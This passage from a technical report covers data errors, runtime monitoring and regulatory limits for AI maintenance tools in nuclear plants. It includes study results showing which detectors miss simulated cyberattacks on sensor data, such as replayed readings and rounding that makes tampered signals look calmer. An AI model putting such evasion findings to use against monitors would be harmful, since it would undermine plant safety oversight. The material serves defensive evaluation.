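For large *n*, the bound is close to 3 ÷ *n*. The 27 successes in the NRC's pump study are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in ten, without accounting for differences between the simulator and a plant. Supporting a claim of less than 1 failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

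The tests must also be independent and represent the conditions in which the tool will be used. A thousand hourly readings from ten fouling events are closer to ten tests than to a thousand, and ten tests without an error give a 95% upper confidence bound of 26% on the error rate. If all the tests involve severe faults at full power, the bound does not apply to slight faults or reduced power.

Real faults will rarely provide enough tests. Even if each of the 94 US reactors had ten seal failures a year, collecting 30,000 would take about 32 years. Developers can simulate that many failures much faster, but the results only put a limit on how often the tool misses faults in the simulator. A plant therefore cannot realistically use testing alone to show that a tool almost never misses a serious fault.

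### Which repairs work?

Each repair can cure a particular flaw, but it can also introduce another.

| Repair | What it can cure | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration of archived readings | A known offset or drift | A new offset, if the assumed history is wrong |
| Relabelling | Missing or wrong faults in the log | The bias of the reviewers or of the model that guides them |
| Reweighting | The wrong share of each class | Distorted probabilities and too much influence for a few records |
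| Simulated faults | Missing faults and severities | The simulator's errors, or a shortcut |
| More inputs | Faults that the existing inputs do not reveal | A new shortcut |
| Physics constraints | Estimates that break conservation laws | Errors spread from a bad sensor to good ones |

Recalibration works well when the history of the error is known. Suppose technicians find that a sensor reads 2.4 °C high 24 months after its last calibration. Developers might assume steady drift and subtract 0.1 °C for each month since that calibration. If the sensor had been accurate until a knock in month 20, this correction would make the readings from before the knock up to 2 °C too low. A comparison with a duplicate sensor could show whether the error grew slowly or appeared at once.

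Relabelling is the most direct way to fix wrong labels, but *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that it can fail to correct errors and can introduce new ones. Relabelling can also bias the data if engineers check only one class of records. For example, if they search the "normal" records for hidden faults but never search the fault records for healthy equipment, every correction raises the recorded fault rate.

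When there is not enough time to relabel everything, the test set should usually come first. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the ImageNet labels left the overall ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, the model that ranked first under the wrong labels fell to 29th after people corrected them, and the model that had ranked last rose to first. The larger models may have learned the systematic errors. When such errors are common, a plant that relies on uncorrected labels could choose the wrong model.

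Reweighting gives rare cases more influence in training without adding information about them. Suppose an archive has 990 normal records and 10 faults, and developers give each fault a weight of 99 so that both classes count equally. A standard formula for effective sample size, (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights), gives about 40, so the weighted archive is about as informative as 40 equally weighted records. One mislabelled fault counts as much as 99 normal records, so developers should check the labels of rare faults before they reweight. Håkansson and Blackett recommend oversampling or undersampling for predictive maintenance, where failures are rare. But given the medical evidence on rebalancing, a plant should check whether the tool's stated probabilities are still correct afterwards.

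Håkansson and Blackett summarise a survey in which 67% of the nuclear applications used simulated data. A plant with records of only a few real faults may do better to train its tool on simulated faults and keep the real ones for testing. Eight real seal failures, for example, would add little to thousands of simulated ones in training. If the tool caught all eight in a test, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 31%, which is weak evidence, but it would come from real equipment.

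Adding inputs can help when the existing ones do not reveal a fault, as with the heat-exchanger leak in the NRC's study. Agarwal and colleagues showed the effect of an extra input in the Salem study by comparing models trained on different sets of inputs. The table gives the average test accuracy and standard deviation over the four periods for three of these sets.

| Inputs | Random forest | Neural network |
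|---|---|---|
| Water temperature rise and motor current | 80.1% ± 3.3 | 80.5% ± 3.1 |
| The same, plus outboard bearing temperature | 85.5% ± 3.8 | 83.0% ± 4.1 |
| All five inputs | 83.8% ± 3.2 | 82.6% ± 3.0 |

The random forest was 5.4 points more accurate with the bearing temperature than without it, but slightly less accurate with all five inputs than with three. The 5.4-point gain is not much larger than the variation between runs. The bearing temperature also mostly follows the seasons, so the repair may have improved the score by adding a shortcut. Data from a year when debris arrived at unusual times would help to test this.

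Physics constraints make a model respect laws that the plant must obey. Developers can add a penalty to the loss:

loss = mean squared error + *λ* × (mass in − mass out)²,

where *λ* sets how strongly the model must respect the balance. This can keep estimates plausible where data are thin. But suppose two meters on the same pipe read 100 and 97.5, and the true flow is 100. A model that trusts both equally and must make them agree will estimate 98.75. It halves the error of the bad meter by introducing an error of 1.25 into the good one. Developers should therefore look for faulty sensors before they impose the constraint.

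Milder uses of engineering knowledge also have mixed results. Switching from raw vibration to the envelope spectrum greatly improved scores on unfamiliar Paderborn bearings, but Vieira and colleagues found that the same change lowered the AUC slightly on the Ottawa bearings, from 0.907 to 0.899.

After any repair, developers need to run the checks again, ideally on test data they did not use to choose the repair. Suppose a team tries ten repairs that have no real effect, and the test scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The best of the ten will, on average, look about five points better than the unrepaired model by chance.

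## How can distorted outputs be detected in service?

When a tool in service gives advice, usually nobody knows the right answer, so a plant cannot score the tool as developers do with a test set. Engineers have to rely on indirect signs of error, and each kind of check misses certain errors.

| Check | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | New readings with the training data | Wrong answers to familiar inputs |
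| Change over time | Recent readings with earlier ones | Errors present from the start |
| Stated uncertainty | Several models, or a model with its past errors | Errors that the models or records share |
| Independent evidence | A reading or recommendation with a separate source | Errors that the separate source shares |

### Unfamiliar inputs

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft landing, gives distribution shift as the main reason to monitor inputs and reject unfamiliar ones.

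A separate limit for each sensor is the simplest monitor, but it ignores how sensors normally vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ).

Here x is the list of new readings, μ is the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each sensor varies and how closely the sensors move together. For two sensors with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the formula becomes

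D² = (x₁² + x₂² − 1.9 x₁x₂) ÷ 0.0975.

Readings of +2 and +2 give a D² of about 4, while +2 and −2 give 160. Each reading in the second pair is fairly ordinary on its own, but the two sensors normally rise and fall together, and here they have moved in opposite directions. If the training readings follow a normal distribution, only 0.1% of normal pairs exceed 13.8, so an alarm set at that value would flag the second pair but not the first.

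The same property makes D² less sensitive when both sensors drift in the same direction. If both drift upwards together, D² does not reach 13.8 until each reads about 3.7 standard deviations too high, whereas 0.6 each is enough if they drift in opposite directions.

Combining data from different operating states can also hide abnormal readings. Suppose a pressure is usually near 100 bar at full power and near 90 bar at reduced power, with equal amounts of data from each. The overall average is 95 bar, so a reading of 95 has a distance of zero even though it is abnormal in both states. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (Islam and Carden, 2026) makes a similar point about factories, that a single model trained on all normal data accepts a wider range of readings. A plant can avoid this problem by keeping a separate average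 and covariance matrix for each operating state.

An autoencoder, like the one in the NRC's pump study, uses reconstruction error instead. For the two sensors above, a very simple autoencoder could store only the average of the two readings and return that average for both. It would turn +2 and −2 into 0 and 0, a mean squared error of 4, and would reproduce +2 and +2 exactly. It would also reproduce +50 and +50 exactly, even though their Mahalanobis distance is over 2,500. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that some autoencoders, including more complex ones, can in practice perfectly reconstruct anomalies far from any normal data.

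Mena, Borrelli and Kerby (2024) tested an autoencoder under easier conditions, adding random noise to some simulated reactor data and setting an alarm threshold from the average reconstruction error and its spread. At the highest noise level, the autoencoder missed only 13 of 13,884 altered points, but only 73.76% of its flags were correct, which implies about 4,900 false ones. Performance worsened each time the researchers reduced the noise. A fixed offset adds no noise, so this test provides little evidence of how well an autoencoder would detect the errors that matter most here.

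Neither method checks the tool's answer. If technicians logged slight leaks as normal, readings from a slight leak will match the training data, and the input monitor will give no warning when the tool wrongly classes them as normal.

### Change over time

A slow drift can stay within normal limits at every reading. As Blakely (2026), in *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, points out, changes can be acceptable individually and significant in total. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds them up. To look for an upward shift, it updates a running total after each reading:

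new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + deviation − allowance).

The deviation is the residual measured in standard deviations. With an allowance of 0.5, deviations of 1.2, 0.3, 1.6 and 0.9 take the CUSUM total to 0.7, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0. If the alarm is set at 5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation triggers it after about 10 readings on average. An alarm on any single reading more than three standard deviations high would take about 44. CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms. If readings are independent, it raises one about every 940 readings, compared with one every 740 for the single-reading alarm.

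*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in simulated environments, draws the same distinction between drift and sudden change. Detectors that look for single outlying readings miss the early stages of a gradual drift, so CUSUM is better suited to detecting it. Mahalanobis-type detectors catch a sudden switch to a new operating state almost perfectly.

Other change-point tests measure how quickly a signal changes, so they can be insensitive to its level. The one in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* could not detect a constant offset of any severity on a real test facility (AUC 0.500), because adding the same amount to every reading leaves the differences between readings unchanged. It also scored a sensor stuck at one value as less anomalous than a healthy sensor, because the stuck one had no noise. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance detected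 the stuck sensor with an AUC of 0.99.

Martingale monitors gather evidence of change while limiting false alarms. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a neural network is used to distinguish new data from old. If nothing has changed, the network can do no better than chance. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by about 1.46 after each correct guess and by about 0.54 after each wrong one. These factors average 1, so the score has no tendency to grow unless the network can detect a difference. If nothing has changed, the chance of the score ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, by Doob's inequality.

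The score needs at least 13 correct guesses to reach 100 and trigger an alarm. With these factors, it tends to shrink unless the network is right more than 62% of the time, so if the new data differ only slightly, the alarm may never be triggered.

Hindy and colleagues tested the method in a flight simulator where an aircraft used a camera to follow a runway's centre line. They added noise to the images to imitate a degrading sensor, or switched to an unfamiliar airport, and repeated each test 100 times.

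| Change | Average iterations to an alarm, new method | Older martingale method |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded sensor | 14.92 | 38.10 |
| New airport | 21.73 | 62.80 |
| None | No alarm | No alarm |

The figure of 14.92 is close to the minimum of 13, so the network's output must have been correct almost every time. That suggests the added noise was easy to detect, and a slow sensor drift at a plant would probably take much longer to detect.

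The researchers ran one monitor on the images and another on the system's outputs. Camera noise should change only the images, while a new airport should change both, so the pattern of alarms helps engineers decide whether to replace the sensor or collect more training data. A plant could use the same method to tell a sensor fault from a new operating state, though a biased input can also change a tool's output.

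The 1% limit applies to each monitor separately, so a plant with 1,000 monitors could expect up to ten false alarms even if nothing changed. The limit also holds only if old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Plant data often fail this condition because river temperature and reactor power follow the seasons and the fuel cycle. A monitor trained in winter may raise an alarm in summer for a real but harmless change. *WATCH* (2025) develops weighted versions of these tests that can check assumptions other than exchangeability.

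### Tests on a sodium loop

Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois has compared four detectors on data from its Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop. The loop circulates molten sodium, the coolant in some advanced reactors, but has no nuclear core. In *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the detectors on normal records, then edited recorded data to imitate cyberattacks. They imitated 12 kinds of attack, including a gradual sensor drift with occasional gaps in the signal, at five levels of severity. The table summarises their 243 experiments.

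| Method | What it looks for | Mean AUC | Lowest and highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection | Sudden changes in a signal | 0.785 | 0.219–1.000 |
| LSTM, a neural network that forecasts readings | Large forecast errors | 0.636 | 0.568–0.823 |
| Dependency violation | Broken relationships between sensors | 0.621 | 0.000–0.823 |
| Autoencoder | Large reconstruction errors | 0.580 | 0.091–0.920 |

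Most of these averages are only modestly better than guessing. Sensor drift was easier to detect than most of the attacks, but its average across the methods was only 0.684. The researchers did little tuning and regard the scores as a lower bound.

Some results were worse than guessing because the detector scored altered data as less suspicious than normal data. In one attack, the researchers rounded a temperature such as 23.47291 °C to 23.5 °C and added noise. Rounding removed the small fluctuations that change-point detection relies on, so the altered signal appeared steadier than the real one. A data historian that rounds its readings could have a similar effect without an attack.

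The later tests in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* also used a real sodium loop, but with 11 detectors and a 0.1% limit on false alarms. The table shows the share of altered readings that the best detector of each type flagged at the second of four severity levels.

| Disturbance | Classical statistics | Neural networks | Sensor relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with gaps | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
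| False oscillation in a flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Earlier readings replayed as live | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The classical methods, which include the Mahalanobis-based detector, detected every reading affected by drift, while the best neural network detected a tenth of them. This is a good reason to try simple methods first, but it is weaker evidence about drift than it looks. Gaps in the signal may have revealed the drift, and a slow drift without gaps could be much harder to detect. The test period also lay within the training period, so the study did not measure how well the detectors work on later data. Comparing the best detector of each type favours the classical methods, because the study tested four of them and only two neural networks.

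None of the detectors caught replayed readings, which were genuine but from an earlier time. Dahm and colleagues did better at Purdue's research reactor, where they replaced some signals with readings from an earlier shutdown and left others unchanged, so that the signals contradicted one another. Their system was 93% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have been about 66% accurate, because about a third of the test readings were false. The system flagged about 81% of the false readings, and most of those it missed came at the start of an attack.

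Alarms based on the error in a single second were 66–77% accurate, depending on the threshold. Averaging the errors over 5 and 60 seconds raised accuracy to 93%. The researchers left sensor drift for future work.

### Setting an alarm threshold

A low false-alarm rate can still produce a lot of alarms:

false flags a day = decisions a day × false-alarm rate.

| One decision every | Decisions a day | False flags a day at 0.1% | At 1% |
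|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 86,400 | 86 | 864 |
| 30 seconds | 2,880 | 3 | 29 |
| Hour | 24 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The 86 flagged windows may represent fewer than 86 separate alarms. If each window covers the last minute, neighbouring windows share most of their readings, so a single brief disturbance can cause dozens in a row to be flagged. A plant can combine these into one alarm, or require several flags in succession before it alerts anyone. Waiting for several flags delays every warning and can miss a short fault.

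The detector's default setting may produce too many false flags for a control room. Blakely and colleagues set the thresholds for their neural networks at the 85th percentile of errors on the training data, so about 15% of similar normal readings would exceed them. At one decision every 30 seconds, that is about 430 false flags a day. The choice of threshold did not affect their AUC scores, because AUC covers all possible thresholds.

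It is better to base the permitted false-alarm rate on the number of alarms that staff can investigate. If engineers can check two false alarms a day across 50 monitors, each of which makes a decision every 30 seconds, the permitted rate is 2 ÷ (50 × 2,880), or about 0.0014% of decisions. To show with 95% confidence that one monitor meets this limit, the plant would need about 216,000 independent decisions without a false alarm, or 75 days of normal data. Successive readings are not independent, so in practice it would need more.

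Raising the threshold also makes the detector less sensitive, as in the NRC's pump study. Because a miss has worse consequences on some equipment, a plant could reasonably accept more false alarms for an emergency cooling pump than for a drain pump.

### Stated uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of models that answer the same question separately. Developers might train five models from different random starting points, or on different random samples of the records. If the answers differ widely, the training data probably do not determine the answer, and an engineer should be cautious about every model's output.

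Agreement among models is weaker evidence that their output is correct. In the earlier example, technicians logged 40% of faults as normal, so a pump with a true fault probability of 0.70 got a learned probability of 0.42. Five models trained on that log might give 0.41, 0.42, 0.42, 0.42 and 0.43. These estimates are close together because all five models learned the same wrong pattern. Adding more models would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.70.

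Conformal prediction gives a range instead of a single answer, and comes with a mathematical guarantee. For a model that predicts temperature, a common version works as follows:

1. Developers set aside some cases, say 99, that the model did not train on.
2. They calculate how far each prediction was from the recorded temperature, ignoring the sign.
3. For a 90% guarantee, they sort these errors and take the 90th smallest. In general, with *n* cases and a permitted miss rate of α, they take the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
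4. They add and subtract that error from each new prediction to get the range.

If the set-aside cases and the new case are exchangeable, then

probability that the range contains the recorded value ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the range is wider. It covers the recorded value, which may differ from the true one. Suppose the prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C, so that the range extends about 1.6 °C either side of the prediction. The effect of a 2 °C sensor offset then depends greatly on when the offset began.

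| Two-degree sensor offset | Range contains the reading | Range contains the true temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Began after the developers set the range | 36% of the time | 90% |
| Present throughout training and service | 90% | 36% |

In the first case, plant staff would soon notice that too many readings fell outside the range. In the second, everything would appear to work as promised.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases, so it can hide poor results for a rare type of pump, just as an overall test score can. Developers can set separate ranges for each type if they have enough cases of each.

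### Independent evidence

The three kinds of check described so far cannot reveal an error that affects training and live data equally, because they all rely on the plant's readings and models trained on its records. As in the earlier pump example, a constant sensor offset cancels out of the residual, so the input resembles the training data, no change is detected, and the models in an ensemble agree.

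A second instrument can reveal the offset. If the true temperature is *T* and the two instruments have errors *b* and *c*, they read *T* + *b* and *T* + *c*, so their readings differ by *b* − *c*. If the errors are similar, as they were for Byron's ultrasonic meters, this difference is too small to reveal the offset.

Physical balances can also be used to check readings where there is no duplicate instrument. Blakely and colleagues tried a program called PRO-AID, which uses the conservation of mass, momentum and energy to work out what related measurements should be. It can also use surrounding measurements to estimate quantities that the plant does not measure, such as the flow in one branch of a pipe. If a discrepancy persists beyond the expected uncertainty, the program ranks possible causes, such as a biased sensor, a sticking valve or a fouled heat exchanger.

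In one demonstration, the researchers added 5 °C and some noise to the recorded temperature of a pipe beside a heat exchanger. The altered reading rose above 250 °C, where the pipe's heater should switch off, but the heater's recorded behaviour did not match the reading. The temperatures around the heat exchanger also no longer matched the expected heat transfer.

Only the second clue would help with an ordinary faulty sensor. The controller would also receive the wrong temperature and switch the heater off, so the heater and the reading would agree. The heat-transfer check is limited too, because it barely changed when the researchers made two temperature sensors drift together. They expected other balances to reveal the drift, but their tests were demonstrations and give no detection rate.

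Balances and duplicate sensors cannot correct a maintenance log, so inspections are needed to find errors in labels. The most useful inspections are of equipment that the tool considers healthy, because engineers following its advice would not otherwise check it. In the earlier example with two types of pump, the tool gave type B pumps a 0.5% chance of a fault when the true figure was 5%. Suppose engineers inspect 60 type B pumps chosen at random and investigate the tool if they find two or more faults. They would have about an 80% chance of catching the error. If the tool were right, the chance of a needless investigation would be less than 4%.

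Later outcomes also provide evidence, for instance when technicians open a pump and find the seal worn, but this evidence often arrives too late to prevent the first failures. According to *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), monitors that track prediction error can also react late, because the error may rise only after the data have changed. The delay is worst when the change is gradual.

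### How weekly retraining hides drift

Monthly retraining hid a slow drift in the earlier bearing example. Weekly retraining on only the latest data makes such drift even harder to detect, because the model lags the sensor by only about a week. Suppose a sensor's reading rises by 0.1% a week while the true value stays constant. Engineers retrain the model every week on the previous week's readings and set an alarm for any residual above 0.5%.

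| Weeks since the drift began | Error in the reading | Residual, model retrained weekly | Residual, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | about 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.6% | about 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 26 | 2.6% | about 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 52 | 5.2% | about 0.1% | 5.2% |

After a year, both the sensor and the retrained model are about 5% off, but the model never raises an alarm. A copy of the original model would raise one in the sixth week.

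Comparing the old and new models before each update helps only if engineers check both against a recently calibrated instrument or another independent reference. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* describes a set-up in which one model stays in use while an idle one is updated and validated. If engineers validate both against the drifting sensor, the new model will always score better because it has learned the sensor's latest error.

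Plants can also keep a fixed set of test inputs and record how much each update changes the model's answers to them. A limit on the total change since the last independent calibration would detect the drift, even though each weekly update changes little. An alarm from this limit or from the original model could mean sensor drift or a real change in the machine, so engineers should find out which before retraining.

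### Checking document assistants

A plant can check a document assistant's answers against the documents they cite, though there are no sensor readings to compare them with. Software can confirm that a cited page exists and contains the number in the answer. In the Farley tests, this check would have flagged the correct answer of 54 psig because it was misattributed, and passed the wrong answer of 55 psig.

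The software therefore also needs to check whether the document applies to the plant and is still in force. A plant could label every document with its unit, revision and status, and require a plant-specific source for any question about a design limit. This would have stopped the answer of 55. The check would not work if the labels were wrong.

A second language model can check whether a passage supports an answer when a simple search for words or numbers is not enough. For example, it might detect the brackets around the 55. But if both models were trained on similar text, they may make the same error in interpreting the passage, so their agreement calls for the same caution as agreement within an ensemble.

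Another quick test is to ask the same question in different words. If the answers disagree, as the Farley assistant's two answers did, staff should refer the question to a person. Staff can also keep a list of questions with verified answers and test the tool against it after every change to the model or the document store.

Experts still need to check a random sample of real answers, because user complaints reveal only the errors that users noticed. As in a blind label audit, the expert should find the answer before seeing the assistant's version. This can uncover an important document that the assistant never retrieved. Questions about safety limits may be too rare to appear often in a random sample, so the plant should sample them and report their error rate separately.

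## What limits on use do regulators expect when the data remain imperfect?

Even after careful checks, a plant's data may contain gaps and errors that nobody can measure. In 2024, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) stated that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". They therefore expect safety to come mainly from the equipment, rules and people around an AI tool.

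### Why the missing probability matters

Safety engineers often multiply failure probabilities. If a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years and the automatic protection fails once in 10,000 demands, an accident is expected about once in 100,000 years (0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 a year).

Now suppose the plant adds an AI monitor, assumes that it misses 1% of such faults, and accepts weaker protection that fails once in 100 demands. The calculated frequency is the same, 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01. But if the training data left out this fault, the monitor might miss it every time, and the real frequency would then be 0.1 × 0.01, or once in 1,000 years. Unless engineers can defend a figure for the miss rate, they have to assume that the monitor fails and check that the other layers of protection are enough.

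Testing can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for cases like those in the test. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK regulator, adds that a model's output can change abruptly between similar inputs. Correct answers for two sets of readings therefore do not guarantee a correct answer for readings in between. Testing every combination would take ten billion tests even for a tool with only ten inputs, each at ten levels.

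None of the three regulators appears to have withdrawn the 2024 statement. Adelard still considers it infeasible for an AI component to match the reliability of conventional software. ONR is now a little more optimistic. In *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), it sees "indications" that suitable design may allow a plant to demonstrate adequate safety for some systems containing AI. This concerns whole systems, so it does not supply the missing probability for the AI component.

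### A defined operating range

Suppose a plant has a tool that recommends how long to defer the overhaul of 40 drain pumps in the turbine hall, all due this year. Technicians fixed many slight seal leaks without recording them, so the tool estimates that a pump past its overhaul date has a 0.2% chance of failing each month, when the true figure is 2%.

The plant can first limit when the tool gives advice. It might allow advice only for the two pump models in the training data, at reactor powers above 90%, and within 24 months of the last overhaul. Outside these limits, the tool gives no recommendation and the pump stays on its normal schedule.

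A consultancy study for the NRC, described in Nuclear Engineering International, calls for similar protection. AI systems would need to identify inputs very different from their training data, flag anomalous outputs and stop errors from spreading.

Limiting a tool to an operating range protects well against gaps in coverage, but it doesn't help with the unrecorded leaks, because the pumps with unrecorded leaks are well inside that range.

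### Limits on the output

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest using conventional systems to limit an AI component's outputs. If every output within the limits is safe, the plant can rely on the limits instead of the AI. In the pump example, conventional scheduling software could reject any deferral longer than three months and allow no more than ten deferrals a year.

| Deferrals allowed | Failures the tool predicts | Failures to expect |
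|---|---|---|
| 40 pumps for 12 months | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 40 pumps for 3 months | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 pumps for 3 months | 0.06 | 0.6 |

The tool underestimates the failures about tenfold in every row, but the limits reduce the number of failures from nearly nine to less than one. They also reduce the savings, since the plant defers far less work.

Engineers should set the three-month limit from evidence that does not depend on the faulty log, such as the manufacturer's data. They also need to stop the tool from repeatedly deferring the same pump's overhaul. Here the operating range prevents this, because a pump that has already had a deferral is more than 24 months past its last overhaul and so falls outside the range.

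Developers can also deliberately make a tool err on the safe side. Adelard gives the example of a face-recognition system that tends to refuse entry. Similarly, the deferral tool could recommend an overhaul whenever the evidence is closely balanced. This is also a systematic error, but the plant has chosen it, and its main drawback is unnecessary work.

### Independent rules and physics

A conventional check can block a deferral if the pump itself shows signs of wear. For example, a pump's efficiency is

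flow × pressure rise ÷ electrical power.

A pump that moves 0.1 cubic metres a second against a pressure rise of 1 megapascal does 100 kW of useful work. If its motor draws 125 kW, its efficiency is 80%. If the motor later draws 135 kW for the same work, efficiency has fallen to 74%. A rule could then require an overhaul, whatever the tool recommends.

The missing leak records cannot affect this calculation because it does not use the maintenance log. But a slight seal leak may barely change the efficiency, so the plant would also need a limit on measured leakage. And if the tool and the rule use the same faulty flow meter, both could be wrong.

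ONR describes a similar arrangement for sorting radioactive waste. An AI component would identify certain items from images, and a separate gamma detector without AI would check their radioactivity. The AI currently detects about 80% of the items, while the existing manual process sends no waste to the wrong place. The detector would be a strong check on the items the AI identifies, but as described it might not examine those the AI misses.

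CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also point out that engineering standards favour the simplest suitable technology. If efficiency and leakage are enough to decide when a pump needs an overhaul, the plant may not need the AI tool.

### Enough time for people to check

Human review is most useful when engineers can check the advice before anyone acts on it. Suppose it takes three hours to compare each deferral with the original work orders and recent readings. An engineer with 20 hours a week for this work could check only 13 of 40 deferrals in the two weeks before the overhauls are due. With the limit of ten deferrals, the engineer could check them all in 30 hours.

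The plant also needs a rule for advice that nobody has checked in time. The safe choice is to overhaul the pump on schedule. If the software treats unchecked advice as approved, the advice will take effect without review whenever staff are too busy to check it.

Adelard warns that plants may adopt AI to increase throughput or to use less experienced staff, and both make errors harder to catch. People can also become a "liability sink", held responsible for mistakes they had no realistic way to detect. Reviewers who see a wrong suggestion may also follow it, as the experiments with clinicians showed.

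Reviewers can also spend their time on the wrong outputs. One use that ONR examined was a tool for finding defects in X-ray images of welds. A radiographer would review every image that the tool marked as having a serious defect, but only a sample of those it cleared. The tool's target is to detect 90% of serious defects. If 1,000 images contained 20 such defects and the tool met its target, it would clear two of them, and a random check of 5% of the cleared images would have only about a 10% chance of including either one.

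The developers had trained and tested these models only on images of defects, so their tests could not show how often the tool would flag a sound weld. In the pump example, the dangerous errors are among the recommendations to defer, so engineers should concentrate on those recommendations.

### Retraining and rollback

A tool that keeps learning in service can change after the plant has approved it. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to show that every possible change would be safe, and assumes that nuclear plants will use models that stop learning before release.

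Periodic retraining also carries risks, because the tool's own advice can keep some faults out of the new records. In the earlier example with two types of pump, worn seals in deferred pumps would go unrecorded, so a retrained model could recommend even more deferrals.

Changing a model to correct one error can affect its answers to every other input, so Adelard expects developers to repeat all their tests after retraining. ONR asks for a proportionate assessment of each change made in service, since not all changes need complete revalidation. The two positions are compatible if a plant treats retraining as a major change and a new screen layout as a minor one.

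Plants can keep the approved model, its training data and its settings to allow rollback to it if a new version performs badly. Rollback does not undo deferrals that the plant has already made, so the plant needs a record of which version influenced each decision. In the pump example, rollback would also restore the original error, because the first model learned from the same incomplete log.

### Moving a tool to a new job

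In 2023, the UK regulators ran a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which they and the industry explored possible uses of AI, including plant maintenance. According to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*, the trial's final report advises plants to assume that existing training data are no longer adequate when an AI system moves to a new operation or phase. It also recommends a separate hazard analysis for each way of using the system.

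This assumption assigns the burden of proof correctly. Suppose the plant wants to use its deferral tool on emergency cooling pumps. Over 24 months, a drain pump might run for 16,000 hours, while an emergency pump that runs for two hours a month during tests would run for 48. A tool that learned to associate wear with running time could treat the emergency pump as almost new, even if its seals had hardened or its parts had corroded while it stood idle.

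ONR expects the plant to validate the system again but accepts that general lessons from the first job may carry over, which can shorten the work. It also recommends starting with stricter controls and relaxing them somewhat if experience shows that they are unnecessary.

For the first year, the plant could record the deferral tool's recommendations but still overhaul every pump on schedule. Technicians would then see the condition of each seal that the tool had rated safe to leave, which is evidence the old log could not provide.

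### The first international RegLab

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), runs an international sandbox called RegLab. Its first cycle took place between August and October 2025 (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025, *International Regulatory Sandbox*). Regulators, plant operators and technology developers examined a hypothetical AI system that monitors live plant data for anomalies. They wrote a mock case for the system's safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, then examined it in two workshops (Nuclear News, 2026, *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*).

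According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants saw possible benefits, including earlier warnings and lower costs, but concluded that having plenty of data is not enough. They called for high-quality, well-governed and representative data, and suggested independent verification and records that let auditors trace the data. They also wanted tight boundaries to keep a tool within the conditions it was trained on.

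They considered explainability essential but insufficient for uses with high safety consequences. In the pump example, the tool's explanation for recommending deferral might be that the log contains no recent seal leaks. That would accurately describe how the tool reached its recommendation, but it would not reveal the leaks that technicians fixed and did not record.

Participants therefore put more weight on defence in depth, especially if a plant used AI to justify running closer to its operating limits. Nuclear News mentions two options: checking AI output against fixed rules or physics models, and using AI only as a second analysis alongside conventional methods.

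The RegLab report recommends working groups to develop guidance on testing AI, setting boundaries on its use and managing the remaining risks. It also calls for more training and for common data structures and terms. Common terms would help with problems like the one in the earlier example, where crews logged seal failures under three different codes.

These conclusions are expert judgements about an imaginary system, with no measurements of how well the safeguards work. They carry some weight because the supporting bodies include regulators from Canada, France, Japan, Spain, the UK and the US. However, Sefta and Smeatham stress that a sandbox does not endorse a technology, permanently change regulation or provide a shortcut through it. An earlier RegLab pilot considered AI that would set plant maintenance autonomously, which goes well beyond the deferral tool. Further cycles run until 2027.

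### The legal position at the end of 2026

Most published advice on nuclear AI is not binding. Plants still have legal duties, which apply whether or not they use AI.

| Place | Binding | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NRC regulations and licence conditions | NRC regulatory guides; the 2024 joint paper |
| United Kingdom | Nuclear safety law and site licences | ONR guidance; the 2024 joint paper; sandbox reports |
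| Canada | Nuclear safety law, licences and the standards they incorporate | The 2024 joint paper |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | No AI rules for plants | Technical reports on good practice |
| European Union | The AI Act, where a tool falls within its scope | Guidance on the Act |

**United States.** NRC regulations generally do not specify which calculation method a plant must use, so they do not rule out AI. Nuclear Engineering International reports two exceptions, based on a Southwest Research Institute study for the NRC. The regulations call for physics-based methods in models of emergency core cooling and of fracture toughness (how well metal resists cracking).

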